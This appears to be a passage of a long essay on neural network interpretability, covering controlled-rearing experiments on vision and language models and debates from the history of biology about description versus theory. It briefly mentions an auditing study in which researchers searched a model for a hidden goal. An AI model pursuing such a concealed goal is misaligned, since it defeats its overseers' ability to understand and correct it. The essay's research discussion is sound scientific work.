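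Newborn chicks are especially convenient for this work. They can walk on their first day and need no parental care, so researchers can put them in a controlled environment straight after hatching (*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). Chicks that have seen only one object can learn to recognise it from new angles.

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, compared chicks with artificial agents that learned in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers. Almost all the chicks came to recognise objects from new angles, but the agents' recognition tended to depend on the view. Because the chicks and agents had matching surroundings, a difference in visual experience is unlikely to explain the agents' poorer results.

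### The same experiment on a network

Researchers have more control over a network's experience than over an animal's, because they can inspect and change every training example. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a feature or ability and a way to test for it.
2. Remove or alter the training examples that seem relevant.
3. Train new networks on the altered data, starting from several sets of random weights.
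4. Train control networks on data from which an equal amount of unrelated material is missing.
5. Compare the networks' behaviour and, ideally, their features and circuits.

Several things can spoil the comparison. A filter may miss some examples, so the network still learns from them. The remaining data may contain indirect evidence, meaning examples that lack the target but share some of its structure. Filtering also shrinks the dataset and can remove other things along with the target. Removing photographs of faces, for instance, often removes images of hair and clothes.

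### A vision network that never saw a face

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, repeated the monkey experiment on AlexNet. They used software and two human raters to remove images containing faces, including those of other primates and cartoon characters. They then dropped categories with too few images left. Together, these steps reduced the training set from about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories to 663,000 in 736.

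| Measure | Ordinary AlexNet | Trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at telling faces from objects | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Face-selective channels in the last convolutional layer | 4 | 2 |
| Average response to faces, relative to the next strongest category | 3.63 | 1.29 |

To run the two accuracy tests, the researchers had to train new final layers on labelled faces. The results therefore show that features learned from other objects are good enough to distinguish faces, but not that the network could recognise faces with no experience of them.

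The deprived network also processed faces more like other objects. Its face-selective channels responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, while those in the ordinary network responded more strongly to upright ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network without experience of faces groups them less tightly, which would make faces harder to separate from objects but easier to tell apart from one another.

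They trained five more deprived networks, and one or two face-selective channels formed in each. But their control was a ready-made AlexNet trained on nearly twice as many images. Some of the difference in selectivity could therefore be due to the amount or variety of data instead of the missing faces.

An untrained network is another useful control. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective units in AlexNets with random weights. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer were face-selective, counting each position in the image separately. Training on images without recognisable faces weakened this selectivity, but so did training on the ordinary dataset, which includes some faces. Selectivity increased only when the researchers added more face images.

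The weak face channels in Xu and colleagues' deprived networks may therefore be partly left over from the random starting weights. Xu and colleagues think the networks instead built them from features of other objects. The two studies counted units differently, so their results don't settle the question. Measuring the same channels before and after training would help.

### Learning a rare phrase from common ones

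In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) applied what they call "controlled rearing" to language models. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. Only 2,448 sentences in their training text, about 0.02 per cent, contained this construction.

The researchers removed these sentences and repeated other text to keep the token count the same. They then tested whether models preferred the correct phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". An answer counted as correct only if the model preferred the correct phrase in all four comparisons, so guessing would succeed (1/2)⁴ = 6.25 per cent of the time. Averaged over three training runs, accuracy was about 70 per cent for models trained on the original text and 47 per cent for models trained without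 the construction.

To check whether missed examples could explain the 47 per cent, the researchers planted 300 phrases with a scrambled word order in the training text. Models learned little from these, and the other results barely changed. This suggests that a few missed examples don't explain the score, but it isn't conclusive, because models found scrambled phrases hard to learn even from many examples. Models that saw phrases like "five beautiful a days" throughout training scored only 37 per cent on them, less than other models scored on the real construction without seeing it.

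Misra and Mahowald then looked for the indirect evidence. Models became worse at the construction when the researchers also removed phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "six months is a long time", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text did less harm. Phrases like "the beautiful five days" look most like the construction, but removing them made almost no difference.

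Patil and colleagues (2024) used similar filtering, which they call filtered-corpus training, on 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the direct examples usually had only modest effects. Such experiments show that indirect evidence exists, but researchers still have to guess what it is.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for it without guessing first. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sentence, i, were missing:

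f(without i) − f ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here f is the model's error on a grammar test, and N is the number of training sentences. The vector q describes how small changes to the weights affect the test error, and gᵢ describes how they affect the error on sentence i. The matrix H corrects for how sensitive the overall training error is to different weight changes. A large positive result means the test error would probably rise if the model were trained without sentence i.

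For each of the same 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues excluded the direct examples and ranked the remaining sentences by a version of this score. They removed the top 60,000, about 2.5 per cent of the text, and retrained the models. For all 15 phenomena and in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points.

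The influential sentences often shared part of the target's grammatical structure. They mattered mainly for their own phenomenon, since removing them usually lowered scores on a different phenomenon by less than half a point. However, some of the largest drops were in phenomena that the original models had barely learned, so the method may disrupt weak abilities most easily.

### From abilities to circuits

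These language experiments measured behaviour, but a model could keep an ability and use a different circuit for it, so researchers also need to examine the model's internals. In 2022, Chan, Santoro and colleagues linked the statistical properties of training data to in-context learning. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced a known mechanism, the induction heads that continue repeated patterns, to particular training samples.

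They calculated influence using only the weights of one attention head and a test of how well it matched repeated tokens. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML and strings of apparent gibberish. They then retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, altering the data from the stage of training when induction heads normally form. Removing at most 10 per cent of the samples, chosen for their influence, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating influential samples made them form sooner. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

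The heads still reached similar strength eventually. They even continued to develop when the researchers blocked learning from 95 per cent of the samples during part of this period. Repetitive text therefore speeds up the development of induction heads, but no small set of samples is essential. This differs from the kitten experiment, where the missing orientation had no substitute. A researcher who examined the altered models too early could mistake the delay for a permanent loss.

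In-context learning improved and worsened along with the heads. Chen and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the first 50. This is better evidence of a causal link than watching the two develop together. But repetitive text might also improve in-context learning without involving the heads, and the researchers acknowledge that hidden factors remain possible.

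They also had a language model write programs that generate text with the same kinds of repetition. Adding this text strengthened the heads in all four models by about 10 to 16 per cent. Patterns found using the 14-million-parameter model worked better in the largest model than patterns found using the largest model itself. The circuit seems to depend more on the structure of the text than on its subject.

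### Restoring the missing experience

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026), the largest study so far, withheld training signals as well as documents. For example, its chess models received every move as input, but training ignored some or all of their predictions when a player was in check. The text was unchanged, so missing context can't explain the result. As a control, the study ignored the same number of randomly chosen predictions, which did not delay the skill.

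They also compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. Otherwise, a model might seem to lack a skill only because it had learned less overall. If f is the fraction of the relevant predictions that training uses, their rule for the odds of a legal reply to check is:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Suppose a fully trained model has odds of 9 to 1, and one never trained on replies to check has odds of 1 to 1. With f = 0.1, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, a probability of about 64 per cent. The model keeps much of the skill because it also learns from the rest of the data.

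A simplified version of this rule predicted the odds in 15 small chess models with a typical error of about 4 per cent. It was much less accurate for six skills in other areas, such as closing brackets, unless the researchers fitted it to each skill.

Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without checks. When first tested on a check, these models ranked the move actually played above every other legal reply in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models. But choosing well among legal replies is easier than recognising which replies are legal. A model that was given replies to check as input, but not trained on them, still gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check.

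The chess models learned this missing part quickly. When the researchers restored the training signal late in training, the models reached the target level with less than 1 per cent of the tokens that a new model needed, not counting a short warm-up. Learning an artificial rule of similar difficulty, made by scrambling the move labels, took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as learning the real one. The models had therefore already learned something specific to the skill, and were not just faster at learning in general.

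The researchers also recorded how the weights changed when a model acquired the skill, then added the same change to later checkpoints from the same run. This greatly improved those checkpoints' replies to check without further training. So a network that fails a test after controlled rearing may still have most of the necessary mechanism. The face-deprived monkeys didn't recover in the same way, which is a reason not to assume that networks have the critical periods found in some animals.

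Recovery was also fast in a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen only 3 per cent of the usual documents about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for an unfiltered model. After the documents were restored to its training data, it closed half of this gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Filtering data to keep a model from learning something dangerous may therefore only delay that learning, if someone can later train the model on the missing data.

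### Does a finished network need a history?

Retraining shows what a feature depends on. Researchers can also follow its development by examining checkpoints saved during training, such as Pythia's. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues that they should do this routinely. As an analogy, she writes that Europeans thought for centuries that a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was being hospitable. The bird looked more like a victim once people considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved.

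Saphra thinks researchers who study only finished networks can make similar mistakes. A feature might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training, or it might have been a necessary step towards something else. An explanation based only on the final network may sound convincing and still be a just-so story.

She gives an example from her own work, in which her colleagues repeatedly trained text classifiers and found that they fell into separate clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that some training runs became trapped in the worse cluster, but those runs might just have been slower. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it, while some others moved to the better one. Her colleagues could not have distinguished these cases from the final models alone.

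Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which Saphra co-wrote, argue more broadly that explaining why a model gave a particular output has limited scientific value unless researchers also ask why the model developed that behaviour. One of their examples is neurons that respond to a single class of image. These looked promising for interpretability, but later studies found that they harmed performance and were a remnant of early training. Easily interpreted neurons can't all be harmful, though, since removing the universal neurons in GPT-2 makes its predictions worse.

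Researchers can sometimes explain a finished network without knowing its history. Two networks with identical weights compute the same thing, however each was trained. Researchers worked out how InceptionV1's curve detectors compute their activations without watching them form. They can also test whether a feature is vestigial by removing it. Saphra accepts that some claims need no history, but her examples of functions that seemed obvious to ancient people include a mistaken one, that the brain is a refrigerator, as well as a correct one, that the heart pumps blood. She also warns that interventions can mislead.

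Training history matters more for explaining why a feature exists and predicting whether another training run would produce it. But watching checkpoints shows only what developed first, and Saphra agrees that causal claims need experiments. Biderman and colleagues describe one led by Angelica Chen in 2024. Her team noticed that a language model suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax before its grammar improved. They then changed when this representation formed and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

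### Why researchers rarely do this with the largest models

Each comparison requires new training runs. Dai and colleagues' main comparisons involved about 250 retrained models, which was feasible because each had only 67 million parameters. Marosi and Antal's Rust experiment at 7 billion parameters compared one filtered model with one unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues calculated influence in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but judged that full retraining would take too much compute, so they did not test whether the samples they found mattered.

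Larger datasets are also harder to filter, because researchers have to find both the direct examples and any related material. Outsiders can't filter the training data at all if a developer keeps it private. *LittleLearner* (2026) avoids some of this filtering by restricting the training data from the start. Its 5-billion-parameter model is trained on data that follow the concepts and language school curricula set for particular ages. Researchers can use one such model to study many kinds of missing knowledge, but they can't isolate the effect of each without further training.

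Researchers can use less compute by experimenting on small models and extrapolating. Marosi and Antal used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters to predict how much later a 7-billion-parameter model would develop six skills if some data was withheld, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But this works only for abilities that small models also develop. Planning a rhyme at the newline may not be one of them, so researchers would probably have to retrain larger models to learn which texts it depends on.

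## Whether description must come before theory

To retrain a network on altered data, researchers usually need some hypothesis about which examples matter. For interpretability as a whole, supporters of the biological approach put description before theory, and they appeal to the history of biology. Their argument has four steps:

1. Biologists began by observing, collecting and classifying.
2. Their descriptions made biology's general theories possible.
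3. The study of neural networks is now at a similar stage.
4. Interpretability researchers should therefore concentrate on description for now.

On a weak reading, the conclusion is that descriptions help researchers form good theories, so a field with few descriptions should produce more, and hardly anyone would disagree with that. On a strong reading, researchers should put off theorising until they have described much more, because theories formed too early will probably be wrong or get in the way.

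*The Role of Theory in Biology* counts models as a kind of theory, alongside broader theories of a subject area and general theories such as evolution. Models need not be mathematical, as Watson and Crick's wire model of DNA shows. In this sense, any account of how a circuit works is already a model, so the strong claim that description must come before theory makes sense only for general theories. Olah and colleagues come close to this claim when they discuss circuit motifs, which they expect researchers to study more successfully after building "a solid foundation of well understood circuits".

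### From Hooke's cork to Schwann's cells

Olah and colleagues' main historical example is the microscope. They write that scientists made little use of it for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* in 1665. Its drawings included the first picture of a cell. They point out that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result and still changed the world, to reassure researchers who worry that interpretability is too qualitative to be taken seriously.

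Hooke had no theory of cells when he drew the empty walls that dead plant cells had left behind in a thin slice of cork. Theodor Schwann published one of the first versions of modern cell theory 174 years later, in 1839. Textbooks often reduce it to three claims: the cell is the basic unit of living things, it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and new cells form in much the same way as crystals. The first two claims have survived, but the third was wrong, because new cells come from the division of existing ones.

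Description came before theory here, but it is less clear that Hooke's kind of description led to Schwann's theory. Early microscopes blurred fine detail and surrounded it with coloured fringes, and much better lenses became available only in the 1820s and 1830s. After the botanist Matthias Schleiden told him about the nucleus in plant cells, Schwann also knew to look for nuclei in animal tissue. Better lenses and a specific idea of what to look for helped end the long delay, whereas another century of drawings like Hooke's might not have.

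Schwann's mistake also counts against the view that theory should wait. If he had held back until he knew how cells form, biologists would have had to wait for his two correct claims as well as the false one, which they corrected within about twenty years by watching cells divide. Olah and colleagues similarly see value in stating a strong version of a claim even if it may be false, and they began their own descriptive programme with three speculative claims about features, circuits and universality. One of these, that features correspond to single directions, was specific enough for Fel and colleagues to challenge six years later with their work on curves.

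### Collecting before Darwin

Natural history before Darwin is probably the best case for the argument's second step. In 1735, Carl Linnaeus published a system that arranged species in groups within larger groups, and naturalists spent the next century adding species to it. Linnaeus had no theory of evolution. Darwin later explained that living things fit such an arrangement because species in the same group share a more recent ancestor. The naturalists had gathered evidence for his theory, though most of them had never considered it.

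Early naturalists made mistakes that a good theory would have prevented. Linnaeus sorted plants largely by the number of stamens in their flowers, which put many unrelated plants together. According to *Is biology too complex to ever understand?*, some early groupings based on appearance or behaviour were plausible but "spectacularly wrong". Feature catalogues carry the same risk if researchers group features by the texts that activate them. Goel and colleagues found that features activated by very similar texts can have quite different effects.

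*The power of theory in the life sciences* (Fine, Creeggan and colleagues, 2026) presents Darwin as a theorist because no particular experiment gave him the idea of natural selection. It quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who called the theory a "novel integration of previously established facts". But this quotation supports the view that description must come first equally well, since somebody had to establish the facts before Darwin could integrate them.

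Darwin thought people needed a theory to observe well. *On the Role of Theory in Biology* (Aghayeva, 2026) quotes his remark that "a good observer really means a good theorist". It also quotes the philosopher William Whewell, who wrote in 1840 of "a mask of theory over the whole face of nature", meaning that people always infer more than they see.

Darwin's career shows how theory can guide description. When he collected finches in the Galápagos Islands in 1835, he did not record which island most of them came from, because he had no reason to think it mattered. He later had to rely on his shipmates' better-labelled specimens. By the time he began his eight-year study of barnacles in 1846, he had written a long essay on natural selection and knew that small differences between individuals were worth recording.

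The philosopher F. S. C. Northrop made this order a general rule in *The Logic of the Sciences and the Humanities* (1947). He argued that scientists must go through a "natural history stage" of observing, describing and classifying before they can construct a deductive theory, and that those who skip it produce bad theories. An essay in Physics Today lists similar stages for every science, with description, collecting and classification before measurement. However, Northrop did not recommend indiscriminate description, because he thought scientists must first analyse their problem to find out which facts are relevant.

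### Genes and receptors before anyone had found them

Biologists have often theorised about parts that nobody had yet observed. Gunawardena (2013), in *Biology is more theoretical than physics*, collects examples:

| Entity | Early theory | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme bound to the molecule it acts on | Michaelis and Menten's equation, 1913 | Britton Chance, about 30 years later |
| Receptor for drugs and hormones | John Newport Langley, 1905 | 1970s |
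| Ion channel in nerve cells | Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, 1952 | Recordings in the 1970s, cloning in the 1980s |
| Gene | Mendel's ratios, rediscovered in 1900 | Structure of DNA, 1953 |
| Tumour-suppressor gene | Alfred Knudson's statistics on an eye cancer, 1971 | First gene cloned in 1986 |

The receptor is a good illustration of how this works. Langley noticed that certain drugs counteract each other and concluded that they compete for a "receptive substance" in the tissue. In 1909, his student A. V. Hill calculated what fraction of this substance would have a drug attached to it:

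fraction bound = D / (K + D)

D is the concentration of the drug, and K is the concentration at which half of the substance is bound. If K is 1, a concentration of 1 binds half of it, 3 binds three-quarters and 9 binds nine-tenths. A muscle's response should therefore rise quickly at first and then level off, and frog muscle responded to nicotine this way. Pharmacologists used the idea of a receptor for most of a century without isolating one. Raymond Ahlquist distinguished two types of adrenaline receptor in 1948, but in 1973 he still called them "an abstract concept".

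These cases count heavily against the strong reading if it means that theorists must wait for a catalogue of parts, but they don't show that theorists can do without description. Hill had measurements of muscle contraction, Mendel had counted thousands of peas, and Hodgkin and Huxley had recorded currents in squid nerve. They all used careful descriptions of a system's behaviour to infer what might be inside it.

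Olah and colleagues proposed superposition after studying a handful of neurons, and researchers later adopted sparse autoencoders largely because of that theory. If Olah's group had insisted on describing every neuron in InceptionV1 first, today's catalogues of millions of features might not exist. The catalogues also rely on the theory's assumptions, such as that each feature is a single direction.

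### What theorists got right about the genetic code

Aghayeva goes further than Gunawardena and argues that biologists have predicted whole mechanisms well before anyone demonstrated them. One of her examples is clonal selection, which Macfarlane Burnet proposed in 1957. Burnet suggested that the body already has a huge variety of immune cells, each making a different antibody, and that an invading microbe causes the matching cells to multiply. Many immunologists had thought instead that the microbe acts as a template for the antibodies against it. Burnet's theory predicted that a single cell would make only one kind of antibody, which experiments soon supported.

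The genetic code, another of her examples, is much less favourable to theory. DNA has four bases, and cells build proteins from 20 amino acids. Pairs of bases would give only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so theorists correctly expected the code to use at least three bases at a time, which gives 64. The next problem was why 64 triplets specify only 20 amino acids.

In 1957, Francis Crick and two colleagues proposed an elegant answer. They supposed that nothing marks where each triplet starts, so only one way of dividing the sequence can make sense. This rules out AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU, because a run of one letter looks the same from any starting point. (U replaces T in RNA, the working copy of a gene.) The remaining 60 triplets form sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, which all appear when any one of them is repeated. Only one triplet in each set can have a meaning, which leaves 20.

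The theory gave exactly the right number, but it was wrong. In 1961, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made only of Us to a cell extract and obtained a chain of a single amino acid, which showed that UUU did have a meaning. Biochemists worked out the rest of the code by experiment rather than deduction. In *Models in biology* (2014), Gunawardena himself calls this episode a "historic defeat of theory".

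Theorists had still helped to pose the question. Fine and colleagues credit the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who had no new data but argued in *What Is Life?* that an irregular crystal must carry hereditary information in a "code-script". They say the discovery of the double helix would not have been possible without this change in thinking, but historians disagree about how much Schrödinger mattered. *"Molecular Biology"—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* cites a suspicion that molecular biologists gave their new science prestigious founders after the fact. It also cites Sahotra Sarkar, who credits Schrödinger with introducing the idea of a genetic code well before 1953.

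### Experiments that explore

Scientists can also experiment systematically without a theory to test. Philosophers call this exploratory experimentation. Friedrich Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent introduced the term independently, according to Beauchemin and Staley. In *Entering New Fields* (1997), Steinle says scientists typically work this way when they have no theory, or even no suitable concepts. He later examined André-Marie Ampère, who began experimenting with currents and magnets in 1820, within weeks of learning that a current deflects a compass needle.

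In *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, Elliott (2007) identifies four main characteristics in Steinle's account. Experimenters vary the conditions systematically, look for "if-then" regularities, revise their concepts or invent new ones, and try to reduce the set-up to what the effect requires. Much of the work on networks fits this description. For example, Cammarata and colleagues systematically varied the curves they drew, and researchers used toy networks to reduce superposition to a few essential conditions.

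Burian's *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* describes how far the biologist Jean Brachet got with very little theory. Brachet began mapping DNA and RNA in embryos in 1927, when most biologists thought that animals had DNA and plants had RNA. By 1940, he could tell the two apart in thin slices of tissue by using an enzyme that destroys only RNA. He saw that RNA decreased as DNA increased, and at first he wrongly supposed that embryos make DNA out of RNA. But he kept improving his methods, and by 1952 he had strong evidence that DNA occurs only in the nucleus, that most RNA is outside it, and that cells need plenty of RNA to make protein. The work had led him to study how cells make protein, which he had not set out to do.

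*Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) comes closer to a direct comparison. Biologists wanted to know which yeast genes become more and less active as a cell prepares to divide. In the 1980s, they could measure only one or two genes at a time, so they chose genes they already had reason to suspect. Over two decades, they found about 100 such genes this way. In 1998, Paul Spellman and colleagues used microarrays, which measure nearly all the genes at once. They took about 400,000 measurements and found about 800 such genes.

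The earlier biologists had a good reason to be selective, but one leading group also believed that only a few genes varied in this way, which would have discouraged anyone from looking for the other 700. However, biologists had worked out how cells regulate the first 100, while Spellman's team mostly had a list. The team searched the DNA next to the 800 genes for shared patterns and used these to form hypotheses about how the genes are regulated.

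Franklin explains the change of method by the time measurements take. When each one takes a day, scientists need a hypothesis to decide which to make. If an instrument can make 25,000 at once, measuring everything and forming hypotheses afterwards is more efficient. Interpretability researchers are in the second position because they can record every activation in a network and train one autoencoder to find millions of features. This efficiency is a better reason to describe networks broadly than anything in the story of Hooke and Schwann, but it doesn't imply that researchers should stop theorising.

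Spellman's team did not work without theory either. They knew that genes act through messenger RNA and that cells pass through a series of phases. Franklin calls this general knowledge background theory, and says the team lacked a local theory about particular genes. Colaço argues in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation* that exploratory experimenters often use local theories too. Neuroscientists who stimulate part of the brain with magnetic pulses use what they already believe about that area to choose a target and interpret the result, but they aren't trying to test those beliefs. Gurnee and colleagues relied on theory much more heavily in their search for a workspace in Claude, because they took the properties they tested from a theory of the brain.

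There is some evidence that too much guidance from theory does harm. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes a simulation by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman. Simulated scientists chose experiments, compressed the results into theories and shared what they had learned. Across a wide range of conditions, those who chose experiments at random ended up with better theories than those who tried to confirm or falsify their theories or looked for cases where theories disagreed. Fine and colleagues, who generally want more theory in biology, cite this work as a warning that scientists who commit to a theory too early may study whatever is easiest to explain.

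The simulation gave random choice an advantage because its creators had already defined the range of possible experiments. Real scientists need background theory to do that. Franklin recalls that Charles Darwin's son George recommended an occasional crazy experiment, such as playing a trumpet to the tulips every morning. Most experiments chosen truly at random would be like this one. Feest and Devezer (2025) argue that psychologists and others who debate research methods still lack guidelines for telling fruitful exploration from harmful exploration, so the label "exploratory" does not guarantee quality.

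### Does the history apply to networks?

The argument's first step is broadly true, although biologists never described things without any theory. In a passage that Aghayeva quotes, the zoologist William Locy wrote in 1908 that facts had accumulated constantly in biology while general truths emerged slowly and periodically. But the National Research Council's *The Role of Theory in Advancing 21st-Century Biology* (2008) concludes that biologists already use theory throughout their practice, including in work that nobody would call theoretical.

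The second step suffers from selection bias. People remember Hooke and Linnaeus because great theories followed, and have mostly forgotten the collectors whose work led nowhere. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 100 fields began with description and 10 of them produced a good general theory, while another 10 began with theory and 3 succeeded. Then 10 of the 13 successes, or 77 per cent, would have begun with description, even though the fields that began with theory succeeded three times as often.

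Gunawardena's list has the same weakness, because it contains only entities that turned out to exist. Aghayeva mentions a theory that proved false, Aristotle's view that fleas and frogs could arise from mud or decaying matter. It survived in various forms until Louis Pasteur's experiments in the 1860s.

Burian discusses a general version of this problem, which he attributes to Joseph Pitt. If philosophers pick historical cases to support a thesis, the cases will be biased, and if they start with no thesis, they will generalise too hastily from a few examples. Burian replies that case studies are still useful when they follow one problem over a long period or compare different approaches to it. The yeast research meets this standard, since both groups studied the same kind of question in the same organism, but an argument that moves from cork cells to language models does not.

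As for the third step, networks do resemble organisms in one way that favours description. *Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities* contrasts the generic objects of physics with the specific objects of biology. The law of free fall applies equally to a feather and an anvil. But no two organisms are identical, and each owes its properties partly to its history. A trained network also has a history, which researchers can't deduce from a general law. Like some young sciences, interpretability also has no agreed paradigm in Thomas Kuhn's sense.

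But interpretability researchers start with knowledge that Hooke and Linnaeus lacked. They have the exact equations that connect every part of a network. They also know the process that shaped it, because people wrote the training algorithm, whereas biologists had to discover natural selection. This lets them prove results about small cases, as Muşat and colleagues did for induction heads, without first surveying large ones.

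The two fields also move at very different speeds. Schwann published his cell theory 174 years after Hooke described cells in cork, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* 124 years after Linnaeus published his system. We can't infer from those delays how long a theory of networks will take, since better instruments can make them much shorter, as microarrays did for the study of yeast. But the cells Schwann examined worked the same way as those in Hooke's cork once had. Anthropic published a catalogue of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and two years later its researchers were studying Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they had waited to theorise until they had described the older model thoroughly, most people would have stopped using it by then.

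## What counts as a result

Researchers who describe networks without a general theory still have to decide what makes a description good. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought mature sciences settle such questions with shared examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm, in his narrower sense, is an achievement that scientists accept as a model of good work, such as Newton's *Principia*. It suggests new puzzles, ways to approach them, and a standard for judging solutions. A field without a paradigm has competing schools that spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals. The field can gain a paradigm when one school solves their shared problems so impressively that others join it.

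Olah and colleagues thought this description fit interpretability, whose researchers had not agreed on what to study or how to evaluate the results. Five years later, Lindsey and colleagues still called the field "pre-paradigmatic".

### Benchmarks, user studies and falsifiable claims

*Zoom In* compares three standards. Researchers with a background in deep learning often want a benchmark, which scores how well a method performs a set task. Those who study how people use computers may prefer a user study, which tests whether a method helps users. *Pando* is a benchmark, and the experiment in which people guessed which photograph would activate a unit more was a user study. Both measure how useful a method is. *Zoom In* proposes a third standard, borrowed from natural science, in which researchers make a falsifiable claim about a particular network and then test it.

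"Zoom In" argues that it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, so it recommends claims about small circuits, which researchers can test by changing a weight. In the simplified dog-head circuit, for example, when the evidence for left-facing and right-facing heads is 1 each, setting the inhibitory weights to zero should change the output from 0 to 2. If the same edit to the real network had no such effect, the account of the circuit would be wrong.

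Claims like this are rigorous but narrow. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about its circuits, but nobody has done this for a whole large model.

Karl Popper's standard for science was falsifiability, which Kuhn thought scientists apply selectively. In his account, they let experiments refute a proposed solution to a particular puzzle, but they don't abandon a guiding theory because of one bad result. Interpretability researchers already behave a little like this. A failed intervention can refute a claim about one circuit, but many researchers still use dictionaries that give each feature a single direction, even though Fel and colleagues found that curves don't fit that scheme.

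### Five kinds of result

Descriptive work produces several kinds of result, and some claim much more than others.

| Result | What it asserts | What would refute it | How far it generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A mechanism operates in this network on these inputs | Interventions fail, or something else explains their effects | No further without new tests |
| Catalogue entry | A feature responds to a certain property | Inputs with the property leave it inactive, or unrelated inputs activate it | To new inputs, for the same network and dictionary |
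| Circuit confirmed by intervention | These parts, connected in this way, produce a behaviour | Changing a part has effects that the circuit does not predict | To the range of inputs tested |
| Recurring pattern | The same feature or wiring appears in many places | It is no more common than in a suitable random baseline | To networks like those sampled |
| New hypothesis | A general explanation that nobody has tested yet | Its predictions fail | Possibly to all networks, but with little support at first |

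Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs". One good case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, such as the claim that a model trained to predict one token at a time cannot prepare a rhyme in advance. But they also write in their introduction that Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps". To support "routinely", they would need to count how often it does so in a representative sample of prompts.

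Catalogue entries are easy to overinterpret, as the look-alike "green" features showed. When Goel and colleagues asked a model what colour a sapphire is, three active features seemed to be about blue, but only one of them changed the answer when suppressed.

### The Dallas claim as a test case

Lindsey and colleagues claim that Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" partly through an intermediate step that represents Texas. This claim has passed a test it could have failed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97 per cent.

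The California features might still promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. Researchers could check by making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city. If Haiku first identifies the state and then looks up the answer, it should say "Los Angeles". Gurnee and colleagues' swap of France for China passed this kind of test, but on a different model and with a different method.

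The California swap also needs a baseline. When the researchers only suppressed "Dallas", Haiku named Sacramento about a third of the time, so some of the 97 per cent may come from a tendency to give that answer by default. The other swaps are less open to this doubt, because nothing suggests that Haiku defaults to Atlanta or Constantinople.

Whether the claim passes can also depend on the threshold. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that researchers should set numerical thresholds before they analyse a network, so that they can't quietly weaken a claim that fails. If Lindsey and colleagues had required at least four of their five published swaps to work at no more than double strength, the claim would have failed, because only the California and Georgia swaps did. With no limit on strength, it would have passed, because all five worked.

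Despite these doubts, the evidence for a "Texas" step on this prompt is good. The broader claim that language models answer such questions in two steps depends on replications in other models, such as Gemma and Llama.

### Exploring without a hypothesis

Lindsey and colleagues think the best way to judge an interpretability method is through qualitative investigations, much as scientists judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. They wanted to examine Haiku with as few assumptions as possible, because training may produce mechanisms that nobody would think to test for. Researchers can often test a specific hypothesis with simpler tools, but Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the hardest part, especially as models become more capable. They found that when a graph works, an experienced reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes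 and usually grasp the overall picture within two hours, though the follow-up tests may take longer.

Their impression that the graphs revealed unexpected mechanisms is untested, because they "did not formally preregister hypotheses or perform a blinded comparison". Preregistering a study means recording the predictions and planned analysis before seeing the results. Preregistration makes little sense for open-ended exploration, but researchers could preregister the interventions that follow, since those are ordinary tests.

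To test whether attribution graphs reveal more than an expert would guess, which interventions can't show, one group could study the graphs while another used only simpler tools. Both groups could write down their proposed mechanisms before anyone ran the deciding experiment. Marks and colleagues did something similar when they gave their hidden-goal model to researchers who did not know the goal and had to find it.

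### Selected successes and false discoveries

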